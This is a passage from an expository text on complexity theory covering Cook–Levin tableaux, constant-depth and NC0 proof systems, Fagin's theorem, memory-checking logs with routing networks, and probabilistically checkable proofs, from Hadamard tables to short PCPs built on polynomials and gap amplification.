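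The checker is a layer of NOT gates, a layer of OR gates and one AND gate. Its size is proportional to the number of cells, which is polynomial in the length of x, so it is an AC0 circuit. It is easy to generate because the same window test repeats at every position and only the top row refers to the input. The circuit for a 1,000-step run has about a million copies of the test but the same number of layers as the circuit for four steps.

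Beyersdorff and colleagues state as folklore that every language in NP has a uniform AC0 proof system. When a proof is faulty, their circuits output a default true statement of the right length. Finding such a statement may take a long search, so "uniform" here means only that some algorithm can produce the circuits, however slowly. A circuit that only accepts or rejects a proof doesn't need a default statement.

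This result has two extensions. First, any proof system with a polynomial-time checker can be replaced by one with an AC0 checker, and an efficient procedure translates each old proof into a new one. Second, every decidable problem, even outside NP, has a uniform constant-depth proof system, although the circuits may be enormous because they grow with the length of the computation.

A tableau certifies only that a particular program accepted a particular input. If the parity machine had a wrong rule, the list of legal windows would contain the same mistake, and the checker would accept the wrong answer.

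### Fagin's theorem

Ronald Fagin proved a version of this result in his 1973 dissertation that mentions neither machines nor circuits. It says that a property is in NP exactly when a formula of existential second-order logic can express it. A first-order formula can only quantify over single elements, such as the vertices of a graph. An existential second-order formula may begin by claiming that certain sets or relations exist, and then continue as a first-order formula. For three-colouring, with E(v, w) meaning that an edge joins v and w, the formula is

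∃A, B, C ∀v ∀w [ (A(v) ∨ B(v) ∨ C(v)) ∧ (E(v, w) → ¬(A(v) ∧ A(w)) ∧ ¬(B(v) ∧ B(w)) ∧ ¬(C(v) ∧ C(w))) ].

A, B and C are the sets of vertices of each colour. The formula allows a vertex to have two colours, which is harmless because dropping one cannot create a conflict.

The formula's existentially quantified sets are the certificate, and its first-order part is the checker. A circuit can replace "for all v" with an AND gate and "there is a v" with an OR gate, each with one input per vertex. The formula has a fixed number of quantifiers, so the circuit has a fixed depth. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, the two quantifiers above produce a million copies of a test that reads seven bits.

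This shows that every property with such a formula is in NP. The converse needs the tableau. A graph has no time steps or tape cells, so the proof names them by tuples of vertices. With 10 vertices there are 1,000 ordered triples, enough to number the rows and columns of the tableau of a run of nearly 1,000 steps. The formula's existential quantifiers introduce an ordering of the vertices, used to define the next row or column, and a relation for each symbol that lists the cells holding it. Its first-order part checks that the top row is correct, every window is legal and the run reaches an accepting state. This part has fixed length, so checking a computation needs only a fixed number of quantifiers over positions.

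### What the record costs

A tableau for T steps has (T + 1)(T + 4) cells, or about T². At one byte per cell, a tableau for 1,000 steps has 1,005,004 cells and takes about a megabyte, while one for 1,000,000 steps has just over 10^12 cells and takes about a terabyte. Nearly all of the tableau is repetition, since at most three cells per row differ from the cells above them.

An ordinary program needs a larger table, because T counts the steps of a one-tape machine, which has to move its head back and forth to fetch data. Simulating a machine with several tapes on one tape can square the running time, so a thousand steps on two tapes may need a table with around 10^12 cells.

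The prover can avoid most of this by recording only what happens at the head. The checker must then confirm that each symbol the head reads is the one it last wrote in that cell, which requires finding the step when the head last visited. Oblivious machines solve this because their head movements depend only on the length of the input, so the right pairs of steps can be wired together in the circuit in advance. *Fast Reductions from RAMs to Delegatable Succinct Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2012) credits Pippenger and Fischer (1979) with proving that a two-tape oblivious machine can simulate T steps of any multi-tape machine in O(T log T) steps. Oblivious machines also appear in *The Cook-Levin theorem* (Balbach, 2023), a second computer-checked proof, written for the proof assistant Isabelle.

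Real programs jump around in memory, and the addresses they visit depend on the data. For these programs, the prover can keep a log with one entry per step, where each entry records the machine's registers and the memory access. The following log has six accesses.

| Step | Access | Address | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | write | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | read | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | write | 7 | 2 |
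| 5 | read | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | read | 7 | 2 |

The checker first goes through the log in time order and tests that each entry follows from the previous one, assuming the values read from memory are correct. It then uses a second copy of the log, sorted by address and then by time.

| Address | Step | Access | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | write | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | read | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | write | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | read | 5 |
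| 7 | 4 | write | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | read | 2 |

In the sorted copy, every read must return the value in the line above it, unless it is the first access to that address. If the prover claims that step 6 read the old value 5, the test fails because the line above shows a 2. In time order, step 5 separates these two accesses, and in a long program they could be a million steps apart.

The checker must also check that the second copy contains the same entries as the first. *Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2014) describes a known proof that feeds the log through a sorting circuit. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use a routing network, made of layers of switches that each take two entries and either pass them straight through or swap them. No setting changes which entries come out, so the prover can choose the settings that sort the log and record the contents of every layer. The checker tests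 each switch separately.

The Beneš network, a standard design, can put 2^k entries in any order using 2k − 1 layers of switches. The record then has 2k columns of entries, including the original log and the sorted copy.

| Steps T | Cells in the tableau | Entries in the routed log |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,005,004 | 20,480 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^12 | 41,943,040 |

A log entry is bigger than a tableau cell because it must hold an address and the registers. At 25 bytes per entry, the log for 1,000 steps takes half a megabyte, which is little better than the tableau. For a million steps, the log takes about a gigabyte and the tableau a terabyte. This comparison favors the tableau, because one step of a real program does far more than one step of a one-tape machine.

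Entries are also too long for a test that reads a constant number of bits. The prover handles this by adding the gate values of the small circuits that compare addresses and carry out instructions. Ben-Sasson and colleagues put the total size of the circuit at a constant times

(|δ| + (log S + w) · log S) · T,

where S is the number of memory cells, w is the number of bits in a register and |δ| is the size of a circuit that carries out one instruction. With about a million memory cells and 32-bit registers, the memory part is (20 + 32) × 20 = 1,040 per step, before the constant. The total grows like T times a power of log T, which complexity theorists call quasilinear. The extra work for the prover is also easy to divide among processors. Given the transcript of the run, it takes parallel time proportional to (log S)².

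### Finding one clause from its number

For some computations, the formula is too long to write out. If T is 2^n for an input of n bits, even a record quasilinear in T is exponentially long in n. To check a single clause, a checker then needs a way to compute that clause from its number.

For T ≥ 2^n, Jahanjou and colleagues construct a 3CNF of size T times a power of log T, together with a small circuit that takes the index i of a clause and outputs the names of its three variables and whether each is negated. Each output bit depends on a constant number of bits of i. Earlier constructions of this size needed an NC1 circuit to compute a clause from its index, and the best circuits for longer formulas, of size polynomial in T, were in AC0.

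To compare each entry of the log with its successor, a checker has to get from entry i to entry i + 1. When we add 1 to a binary number, as when 0111 becomes 1000, the top bit of the result depends on all the bits below it, so a circuit that reads a constant number of bits cannot compute it. Jahanjou and colleagues avoid this addition by having the routing network carry each entry to the far end of the row where its successor starts, instead of delivering a sorted list. The two entries to be compared then have the same row number. The network's wiring needs only shifts, bit flips, and additions on numbers short enough to write in a longer, redundant notation.

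Williams's proof that NEXP is not contained in ACC0 needs a circuit that generates clauses in this way. Williams thought it "hard (perhaps impossible)" to do this within ACC0 and worked around the problem. Local reductions make the workaround unnecessary. They also show that three-colouring is as hard as any problem in NEXP when a small NC0 circuit describes the graph, which can then have exponentially many vertices.

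### One bad cell

A single test therefore takes little work even when the certificate is very long, but the number of tests is still a problem. A tableau for T steps has T(T + 2) windows, and a prover can cheat by running the machine honestly, changing the state once and continuing correctly from there. At most three windows then fail. In a run of 1,000 steps, that is three out of 1,002,000, and a checker that tests 10,000 windows at random finds one of them about 3% of the time. For an even chance, it has to test more than 200,000 windows, or more than 200 billion in a run of a million steps.

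The log is shorter than the tableau, but a single false read in it also causes only a few tests to fail. A checker that can read only a few places in the record will usually miss the error unless the prover first encodes the record so that a single error affects much of it.

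## How weak the checker can be made

When the tableau check is written as a 3CNF, each test reads at most three bits, and a single AND gate combines the results. That AND is the only gate whose fan-in grows with the input, and without it the checker would be in NC0.

An NC0 circuit that only accepts or rejects is too weak to serve as a checker. With two-input gates, a circuit of depth 6 reads at most 64 bits of the statement and certificate together. Suppose it accepts some certificate for the claim that a 100-bit string has an odd number of 1s. It ignores at least 36 bits of the string, and if one of them is flipped, the claim becomes false but the circuit still accepts the same certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a different case in 2007, in which the checker exchanges messages with its prover.

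### Certificates that generate statements

A proof system can output the statement it has proved instead of accepting or rejecting. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines such a system as a polynomial-time function f that maps strings onto a set L of true statements. The system is complete because f is onto, and sound because f outputs only members of L.

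Beyersdorff and colleagues keep the definition but require f to be an NC0 function. Each output bit then depends on a constant number of certificate bits, but the output bits together can depend on the whole certificate.

Checking a particular claim still requires comparing it with the circuit's output, and testing two strings for equality takes a wide AND gate. That gate no longer reads the certificate, but in exchange the circuit has to output a true statement for every string of the right length, including a forged certificate.

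An NC0 circuit cannot output a fixed default statement whenever a certificate is faulty, because every output bit would then have to depend on every test. It has to repair the statement near the fault instead.

### Repairing the statement

Running products are the easiest case. The usual checker receives a sequence g₁, …, gₙ of group elements along with its running products h₁, …, hₙ. The NC0 circuit receives only the running products and computes the sequence from them:

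gᵢ = hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ hᵢ, where h₀ is the identity and hₙ is fixed at the claimed product.

Multiplying the circuit's outputs together cancels each h with the next inverse and leaves only hₙ, so the sequence has the claimed product whatever list the prover supplies. The circuit can output every sequence with that product, because the prover can supply the sequence's own running products as the list. In the group A5, each output element depends on 12 certificate bits.

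For parity, each output bit of the NC0 circuit is 1 when two neighbouring running parities differ. An earlier example used a forged list of running parities to support the false claim that 10110100, which has four 1s, has parity 1. Given that list, the circuit outputs a different string, whose parity is 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
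| Forged running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit's output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output has three 1s, so its parity is 1. It differs from the claimed string at position 6, where the forged list has its mistake.

This method relies on inverses, and OR has none. If one of two bits is 1, their OR is 1 whatever the other bit is, so the running ORs don't determine the string. To generate the strings with at least one 1, the prover therefore supplies both a string a₁ … aₙ and its running ORs b₁ … bₙ₋₁, and the circuit sets b₀ = 0 and bₙ = 1. The output is

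wᵢ = aᵢ if bᵢ₋₁ ∨ aᵢ = bᵢ, and wᵢ = 1 otherwise.

If every step is consistent, bₙ is the true OR of the string, so the string contains a 1. If some step is inconsistent, the circuit writes a 1 at that position. For example, the string 0000 with the false running ORs 0, 1, 1 becomes 0100.

Addition works in a similar way. The prover supplies two numbers and the carries, and the circuit computes the sum. If the two digits and the incoming carry in some column do not produce the recorded outgoing carry, the circuit replaces both digits with that outgoing carry, which makes the column consistent. For example, in the binary sum 011 + 001 = 0100 (3 + 1 = 4), changing the carry out of the middle column from 1 to 0 makes the circuit output 001 + 001 = 0010 (1 + 1 = 2), which is also true.

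The same approach works for an NP-complete problem. Beyersdorff and colleagues describe a system, due to Cryan and Miltersen, for satisfiable 3CNF formulas written with one bit for each possible clause, or 1,293,600 bits for 100 variables. The prover supplies a formula and an assignment, and the circuit deletes every clause that the assignment makes false. Each output bit depends on one bit of the formula and three of the assignment.

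### Linear-size certificates

If each output bit depends on at most c certificate bits, at most cn certificate bits matter for a statement of n bits, so an NC0 proof system needs only certificates of linear size. A nondeterministic machine can guess such a certificate, run the circuit and compare the output with the statement in linear time, provided the circuits are simple enough to generate. Some NP problems need more than linear nondeterministic time, by the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, so they have no NC0 proof system of this uniform kind.

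Error-correcting codes give a limit that does not depend on uniformity. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, that all differ from one another in many places. *Sampling and Certifying Symmetric Functions* (Filmus, Leigh and colleagues, 2023) considers codes with at least 2^(αn) codewords of length n, any two of which differ in at least βn places. At least αn certificate bits must affect the output for it to range over that many codewords. For some setting of the other bits, changing one of these bits changes the output to a different codeword, so each of them affects at least βn output bits. This gives at least αβn² pairs of a certificate bit and an output bit it affects. There are only n output bits, so at least one of them depends on αβn or more certificate bits. If α and β are both 0.1 and n is 10,000, that is 100 bits.

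### Exactly one 1

Some much simpler sets also have no NC0 proof system. One is Exact-OR, the set of strings with exactly one 1. An AC0 circuit can recognise these strings without a certificate by checking that there is a 1 and that no two positions hold a 1. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove that no NC0 circuit family, even a non-uniform one, generates exactly this set.

Suppose the circuit's possible outputs are exactly the n-bit strings with a single 1, and each output bit depends on at most c certificate bits. For each position i, some certificate produces the string with its 1 in position i. Any certificate that agrees with it on the bits that position i depends on also puts a 1 there, so it produces the same string. At least a 1/2^c share of all certificates therefore produces that string. The shares for the n strings cannot overlap, so n/2^c is at most 1 and c is at least log₂ n. With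 c = 3, for example, n can be at most 8.

A circuit of fixed depth can therefore generate at most a fixed number of these strings, however long they are. At depth 3, an output bit depends on at most eight certificate bits, so the circuit produces at most 256 strings. But the depth required to generate all the strings grows very slowly with their length. Strings of a million bits need c to be at least 20, which two-input gates can reach at depth 5.

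### Majority

The lower bound for majority is harder to prove. Let n be odd, and suppose a circuit generates exactly the strings of length n in which more than half of the bits are 1. Two output bits are neighbours if they depend on a common certificate bit. Suppose output bit i and its neighbours make up at most half of the string. Then some certificate produces a string with the fewest 1s allowed, (n+1)/2, in which bit i and all its neighbours are 1. Changing the certificate bits that bit i depends on can make bit i 0. This affects only bit i and its neighbours, which were all 1, so the circuit now outputs a string with too few 1s, which is a false statement.

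This argument fails if a few certificate bits affect a large part of the output. Beyersdorff and colleagues handle those bits in stages and show that no constant number of certificate bits per output is enough. The original bound grew extremely slowly, like log* n, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n to reach 1. Filmus and colleagues raised it to a constant times √(log n) with a simpler proof.

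If each output bit depends on at most d certificate bits, then for every k, at least a constant times n/(dk) certificate bits affect k or more output bits. Summing over all k gives at least about (n log n)/d pairs of a certificate bit and an output bit that depends on it. There are at most nd such pairs, so d² must be at least proportional to log n.

### Checking and solving

A statement that is harder to decide is not always harder to certify in NC0. In the table below, a problem "complete for" a class is one of the hardest in it. The circuit-value problem is to find the output of a circuit laid out on a grid, and its proof system changes gates that disagree with the recorded values.

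| Set of true statements | Deciding without a certificate | NC0 proof system |
|---|---|---|
| Strings with an odd number of 1s | not in AC0 | yes |
| Sequences in A5 with the identity as product | complete for NC1 | yes |
| Circuit values on a grid | complete for P | yes |
| Satisfiable 3CNFs, one bit per possible clause | complete for NP | yes |
| Strings with exactly one 1 | in AC0 | no |
| Strings with more 1s than 0s | in TC0, not in AC0 | no |

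The useful property is that a local fault can be repaired locally. For example, deleting a clause never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Exact-OR lacks this property, because writing a 1 into a string may violate it if the string has another 1 far away.

A finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right, and has a fixed number of states. The sets of strings such automata recognise are called regular languages. Beyersdorff and colleagues construct an NC0 proof system for any regular language recognised by a strongly connected automaton, meaning one that can get from any state to any other.

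An automaton that counts 1s modulo 3 is an example. For a string of even length, the prover supplies the string and the remainder after every second bit. Two bits can contain zero, one or two 1s, so they can take the automaton from any remainder to any other, and the circuit can replace any pair that disagrees with the recorded remainders. This doesn't work for an automaton for Exact-OR, because once it has read a 1 it can never return to its starting state.

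A proof system has to produce every true string, but it can produce some more often than others. Producing them all with equal probability is harder. Filmus and colleagues conjectured that NC0 circuits given random bits cannot do this even approximately for multiples of 3, and *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits* (2025) reports that later work confirmed the conjecture.

A small change to a problem can also destroy its NC0 proof system. In *Small Depth Proof Systems*, Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) point out that the set of strings with at least two 1s has an NC0 proof system, but the set with at most one 1 does not. They also show that there is none for pairs of isomorphic graphs, which differ only in how their vertices are labelled, although an ordinary checker can confirm that two graphs are isomorphic when given the relabelling. The lack of an NC0 proof system therefore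 rules out only circuits that turn every possible certificate into a true statement, and the claim may still be easy to check with local tests and one wide AND.

### Slightly deeper circuits

Krebs and colleagues show that every regular language has a proof system with two-input gates and depth proportional to log log n. Exact-OR needs at least this much depth, up to a constant factor.

Their construction divides the string into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single bits. For each interval, the prover records the automaton's state at the start and at the end. An interval is consistent if its recorded states agree with those of its two halves and some string could take the automaton through each half. For each output position, the circuit checks all the intervals that contain it, which number 11 in a string of 1,024 bits. If they are all consistent, the circuit copies the prover's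 bit. Otherwise, it replaces the largest inconsistent interval with a fixed string that leads from the recorded start state to the recorded end state.

For majority, and for any other minimum number of 1s, the prover records how many 1s each interval contains. An interval is consistent if its count is at most the sum of the counts for its halves. The circuit fills any inconsistent interval with 1s. Suppose a string of eight bits must contain at least five 1s, and the prover supplies 11001000 and claims two 1s in the left half and three in the right. These counts add up to five, so the whole string is consistent. In the right half, the prover records one 1 in the first pair and none in the second. These add up to less than three, so the circuit changes the right half to 1111 and outputs 11001111, which has six 1s.

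In this system each output bit depends on about (log n)² certificate bits, because there are about log n counts of about log n bits each. The circuit's depth is again proportional to log log n. Krebs and colleagues asked whether majority needs this much depth. The later bound of Filmus and colleagues implies that it does, up to a constant factor, because an output that depends on √(log n) bits needs depth of at least ½ log₂ log₂ n.

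Even this depth is not enough for all of NP, since the error-correcting codes need depth proportional to log n. But one wide AND gate is enough for any NP problem in which the all-zeros string is a true statement. The prover supplies the statement, its witness and the value of every gate in the circuit that checks them. One AND gate combines the local checks, and the checker ANDs its result with each bit of the statement to produce the output. If any check fails, the output is all zeros, which is still a true statement.

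### Tautologies

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment. Cook and Reckhow show that tautologies have a proof system with polynomial-length proofs exactly when NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Ruling out polynomial-size AC0 proof systems for tautologies would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, which implies that P differs from NP. Cook and Reckhow also conjecture that no conventional proof system for tautologies has polynomial-length proofs.

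Ruling out NC0 proof systems should be much easier, since these cannot even generate the strings with exactly one 1. Krebs and colleagues tried and failed, then turned to an easier version, in which the formula is an OR of terms with at most two literals each. The standard algorithm reduces this version to directed reachability, which asks whether a path of one-way edges leads from a vertex s to a vertex t.

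There is an NC0 proof system for the claim that a directed graph has no path from s to t. The prover supplies a graph and a set of vertices that contains s but not t, and the circuit deletes every edge that leaves the set. For undirected graphs, there is also an NC0 proof system for the claim that s and t are connected.

That circuit combines the chosen triangles, keeping only the edges that lie in an odd number of them. Every vertex in the resulting graph has an even number of edges. The circuit then adds the edge between s and t, or removes it if it is already present, so that s and t become the only vertices with an odd number of edges. Each connected part of a graph has an even number of such vertices, so s and t must lie in the same part. The prover may then add any other edges. The triangles come from a fixed list in which no edge appears more than six times, so each output bit depends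 on at most seven certificate bits. The argument does not carry over to one-way edges, and Krebs and colleagues left directed reachability open.

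## Probabilistically checkable proofs and checking by a few random reads

Random spot checks usually miss the few illegal windows in a long forged tableau. Repeating the tableau a thousand times doesn't help, because the share of illegal windows stays the same. Arora and Barak note in *Computational Complexity* that the Cook–Levin formula always has an assignment that satisfies almost all of its clauses, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. They quote Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who in 1988 called computation "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", because a tiny change can turn a rejecting run into an accepting one.

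A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a certificate encoded to remove this weakness. If the claim is false, a constant fraction of the tests fail whatever the prover writes, so a few random tests will probably include one that fails.

### The PCP theorem

A PCP checker receives the whole n-bit input x. It tosses r(n) coins, uses x and the coins to pick q(n) places in the proof, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. Arora and Barak's definition has two conditions.

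- If the claim about x is true, some proof makes the checker accept with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, the checker rejects every proof with probability at least 1/2.

PCP(r(n), q(n)) is the class of problems that have such a checker, up to constant factors in r and q. The PCP theorem, which two papers established in 1992, says that

NP = PCP(log n, 1).

The 1 means that the number of reads does not grow with n. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005) note in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* that reading three bits is enough to reject false claims with probability almost 1/2. Running the checker 20 times with fresh random bits cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million, however long the certificate is.

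The number of coins is logarithmic in n, so they have only polynomially many outcomes, and there is one test for each. The tests can therefore read at most q × 2^r bits of the proof, which is polynomial in n. This makes one half of the theorem easy to prove. A polynomial-time checker can read all of these bits and run every test, so every problem with such a PCP is in NP.

The theorem has an equivalent form about formulas. For some constant ρ below 1, a polynomial-time procedure turns any NP claim into a 3CNF. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies every clause, and if it is false, every assignment satisfies less than a fraction ρ of them. To get this formula from a PCP checker, we can introduce one variable for each proof bit and write the test for each outcome of the coins as clauses. A test on three bits takes at most eight clauses, so if half the tests fail, at least 1/16 of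 the clauses are false. According to Arora and Barak, a stronger theorem by Håstad allows any ρ above 7/8. No smaller ρ is possible when every clause has three different variables, because a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

### Two tables for a system of equations

Arora and Barak give a full proof of a weaker theorem, in which the PCP is exponentially long and certifies that a system of quadratic equations has a solution. The arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so adding bits gives their parity and multiplying them gives their AND. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is NP-complete because an equation can describe a gate. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, the equation is gg + ab = 0. A solution to the system can therefore be the list of gate values in an ordinary certificate.

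The lecture notes *NP ⊆ PCP(poly(n), O(1))* give the following example.

u₁u₁ + u₂u₃ = 1

u₁u₂ + u₂u₂ + u₃u₃ = 0

u₁u₁ + u₂u₂ + u₃u₃ = 1

Its only solution is u = (1, 0, 0). The prover writes two tables instead of the solution. For each subset of the variables, the table f lists the parity of the variables in that subset. The table g does the same for each subset of the nine products uᵢuⱼ. A string of bits names each subset, with a 1 for every member, so 101 is the subset {u₁, u₃}.

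| Subset | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table f has 2³ = 8 entries and g has 2⁹ = 512, so a three-bit solution becomes a proof of 520 bits. With n variables, the proof has 2^n + 2^(n²) bits.

Under this encoding, the Walsh–Hadamard code, the f tables of any two different solutions differ in exactly half of their entries. For any variable on which the solutions differ, we can pair each subset that lacks the variable with the same subset plus the variable. Adding the variable changes exactly one of the two parities, so the tables disagree on exactly one subset in each pair. Arora and Barak call this result the random subsum principle, and the tests below use it repeatedly.

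### Testing the tables

The left side of each equation is the parity of some products, so one entry of g contains it. Looking up every equation would take too many reads, so the checker tosses a coin for each equation, adds the chosen equations, and looks up the left side of the sum. For example, adding the first and third equations gives u₂u₃ + u₂u₂ + u₃u₃ = 0. If at least one equation fails, exactly half of the possible sums fail, by the pairing argument above.

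If the right side of the first equation is changed from 1 to 0, the system has no solution. A cheating prover could still write the tables for (1, 0, 0). The first equation then fails and the other two hold, so the random-sum check fails half of the time.

The prover can avoid this by writing a g that does not match f, for example one filled in as if u₁u₁ and u₂u₃ were 1 and the other seven products were 0. All three equations then hold, even though u₂ and u₃ are both 0 in f, so their product should be 0. To catch this, the checker picks two random subsets of the variables, r and r′. The product f(r)f(r′) should equal the entry of g for the parity of all products uᵢuⱼ with uᵢ in r and uⱼ in r′, so the checker compares the two. Here they differ when r contains u₂ and r′ contains u₃, which happens with probability 1/4. Arora and Barak prove that any mismatch between f and g fails this test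 with probability at least 1/4, so ten trials miss it less than 6% of the time.

Both tests assume that the entries of a table are parities of the same bits, and a prover can violate this as well. Four of the eight possible sums of equations fail for (1, 0, 0). The prover can write the correct g for (1, 0, 0) but flip the four entries that the checker would read for these sums. Every sum then appears to hold, and the consistency test also passes because it never reads those four entries.

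The checker has two defences against this. The linearity test, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced in 1990, picks two random subsets x and y and checks that

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

where x + y contains the variables that are in exactly one of the two. It does the same for g. A genuine table always passes. A table that differs from every genuine table in at least a share ε of its entries fails with probability at least ε, according to *Notes on Complexity Theory*.

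A short proof of this bound uses Fourier analysis. For each genuine table, let a be the share of entries on which the prover's table agrees with it, minus the share on which they disagree. The prover's table passes the test with probability ½ + ½Σa³, where the sum runs over all genuine tables. The squares a² sum to 1, so Σa³ is at most the largest a. If the nearest genuine table differs from the prover's in a share ε of the entries, the largest a is 1 − 2ε, and the prover's table passes with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε.

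In the forgery, four of the 512 entries are wrong, and a single linearity test detects the errors about 2.3% of the time. In a larger table, it would almost never detect them. With 20 variables and 20 equations, for example, the prover has to flip only 2^19 of the 2^400 entries.

The other defence is self-correction, which protects the check against a small number of wrong entries. To find the entry of g at z, the checker picks a random z′, reads the entries at z′ and z + z′, and adds them. In a genuine table, the sum equals the entry at z. Each of the two positions is uniformly random on its own, so if a share δ of the entries is wrong, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2δ. In the forgery, the checker gets the true value at least 98% of the time, and the false equation fails again.

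Arora and Barak's checker first tests whether each table is within 0.1% of a genuine one. This takes about 700 linearity tests per table, or about 4,200 reads in total. The consistency test and the random sum take another 62 reads. A false claim passes one round with probability at most 0.8, so four rounds bring this below 1/2. They use about 17,000 reads, regardless of the number of variables.

This is an impractical way to check a solution. For ten variables, the proof already has about 10^30 entries, and it would be easier for the checker to read the ten bits of the solution. But shorter PCPs use these tables on pieces small enough that the exponential length is acceptable.

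### Shorter proofs from polynomials

Encoding a list as a polynomial spreads mistakes almost as well as a table of parities and takes much less space. For any list of h numbers modulo a prime p slightly larger than 10h, exactly one polynomial of degree below h takes these values at the points 1 to h. The prover writes down this polynomial's value at all p points. Two different polynomials of degree below h agree at fewer than h points, just as two different lines cross at most once. Two lists that differ in a single number therefore have tables that differ in more than 90% of places, and each table is only about ten times as long as its list.

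The tests also become a polynomial. Park and Fan (2026) outline one version in *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*. The prover takes the values that satisfy the 3CNF for a run and encodes them as a polynomial A. Each test becomes an expression in a few values of A that equals 0 when the test passes. These expressions are the values of a single polynomial P at h points. P is 0 at all of them exactly when it is a multiple of Z, the polynomial whose zeros are those h points. The prover writes down the quotient P/Z, and the checker confirms at a random point that the quotient times Z equals P. If any test fails, P is not a multiple of Z, and any low-degree polynomial the prover writes in place of the quotient gives the wrong product at most points.

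The checker also has to confirm that the tables are close to polynomials of low degree, as the linearity test did for parities. Ben-Sasson and Sudan's method does this by folding. With a fold of 1,000, the term X^2345 becomes X^345·Y², where Y stands for X^1000. A polynomial of degree below a million in X then has degree below 1,000 in each of X and Y, and the prover writes the values of this two-variable polynomial on a grid. The checker picks a random row or column, which should hold the values of a polynomial of degree below 1,000, and tests it in the same way with a fold of about 32. Each round reduces the degree to about its square root, so the number of rounds grows only as log log n.

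The number of reads still grows like a power of log n. To reduce it, the prover can use proof composition, which attaches to each test a smaller proof that the bits it reads would pass. The checker then reads only a few of these bits and a few bits of the smaller proof. This works only if the bits of a failed test are far from any bits that would pass, because the checker reads too few of them to notice a small difference. Ben-Sasson and colleagues designed their 2005 PCPs to have this property. With a constant number of reads, they reached a length of n × 2^((log n)^ε) for any ε > 0, and asked whether n times a power of log n was possible.

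### Gap amplification

Dinur proved the PCP theorem by enlarging the gap, which is the share of tests that must fail when the claim is false. Her method starts with a graph in which each vertex has a label and each edge is a test on the labels at its two ends, as in three-colouring. At first, the gap may be as small as one edge in a million. Each round of the method has three steps.

1. The prover adds edges so that the graph is well connected and every vertex has the same number of neighbours.
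2. Each vertex gets a new, longer label that states the old labels of all vertices within some fixed distance t. A new test follows a short random walk and checks the old tests along the way, using the statements at both ends. Many walks cross the same faulty edge, so a larger share of the new tests fail.
3. The new labels are too long, so the prover replaces them with short ones by attaching a small proof to each test, as in proof composition. The labels have constant size, so even an exponentially long encoding costs only a constant factor.

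Each round multiplies the length by some constant c and at least doubles the gap, until the gap reaches a fixed constant. Raising the gap from one in a million to a constant takes up to 20 rounds, which can multiply the length by c^20, a large factor. Starting from a tableau or any other plain record of length N takes about log₂ N rounds, so the length becomes a power of N. But if the prover starts with the polynomial construction, where the gap is already one over a power of log N, the number of rounds is proportional to log log N, and the length is multiplied only by a power of log N.

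This combination answered the question from 2005. In *Combinatorial PCPs with Short Proofs*, Meir (2013) asked whether the polynomials are necessary. He obtained proofs nearly as short, of length n × (log n)^O(log log n), using polynomials only to build error-correcting codes. Removing polynomials altogether raised the first factor from n to n⁴.

### Lengths and error rates

The table below gives some known trade-offs. In the lengths, n is the number of variables for the Hadamard tables and the size of the formula or circuit for the other constructions. A symbol is a block of bits whose size does not depend on n, except in Moshkovitz and Raz's construction, where it may grow with n.

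| Construction | Length | Reads | Chance of accepting a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard tables | 2^n + 2^(n²) | constant | 1/2 |
| *Small PCPs with low query complexity* | n^(3+o(1)) | 16 bits | close to 1/2 |
| Ben-Sasson and colleagues | n × 2^((log n)^ε) | constant | any constant |
| Ben-Sasson and Sudan, with Dinur | n × a power of log n | constant | 1/2 |
| Moshkovitz and Raz | n × 2^O(√log n) | 2 symbols | can shrink as n grows |
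| Bafna and colleagues | n × (log n)^C | 2 symbols | any constant |

Park and Fan report that in October 2026 the shortest known constant-read PCPs for a run of T steps still had length T times a power of log T. Bafna, Minzer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* that gap amplification alone leaves an error of at least 1/2. The standard way to get a smaller error with two reads was parallel repetition, in which each symbol of the new proof answers t tests at once. This raises the proof's length to the power t.

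Bafna and colleagues avoid most of that growth. In their construction, each symbol records the prover's answers for a whole group of positions, and the checker compares two overlapping groups. Writing down every group of 100 positions out of a million would take about 10^442 symbols. A high-dimensional expander, a sparse structure in which small groups overlap very evenly, provides a much smaller collection of groups that works almost as well. The power C depends on the error, and *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs* (2026) improves it to exp(O(ε^−a)) for an error of ε, where a is a constant. If a and the hidden constant were both 1, an error of 10% would mean a factor of (log n)^22,026.

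A checker that only needs a small error can repeat a test with fresh coins and make more reads. Two-read PCPs with a small error matter more for proving that approximation is hard. For example, Bafna and colleagues derive a lower bound on the time needed to distinguish satisfiable 3CNFs from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once. This bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 would refute, but the PCPs do not depend on that hypothesis.

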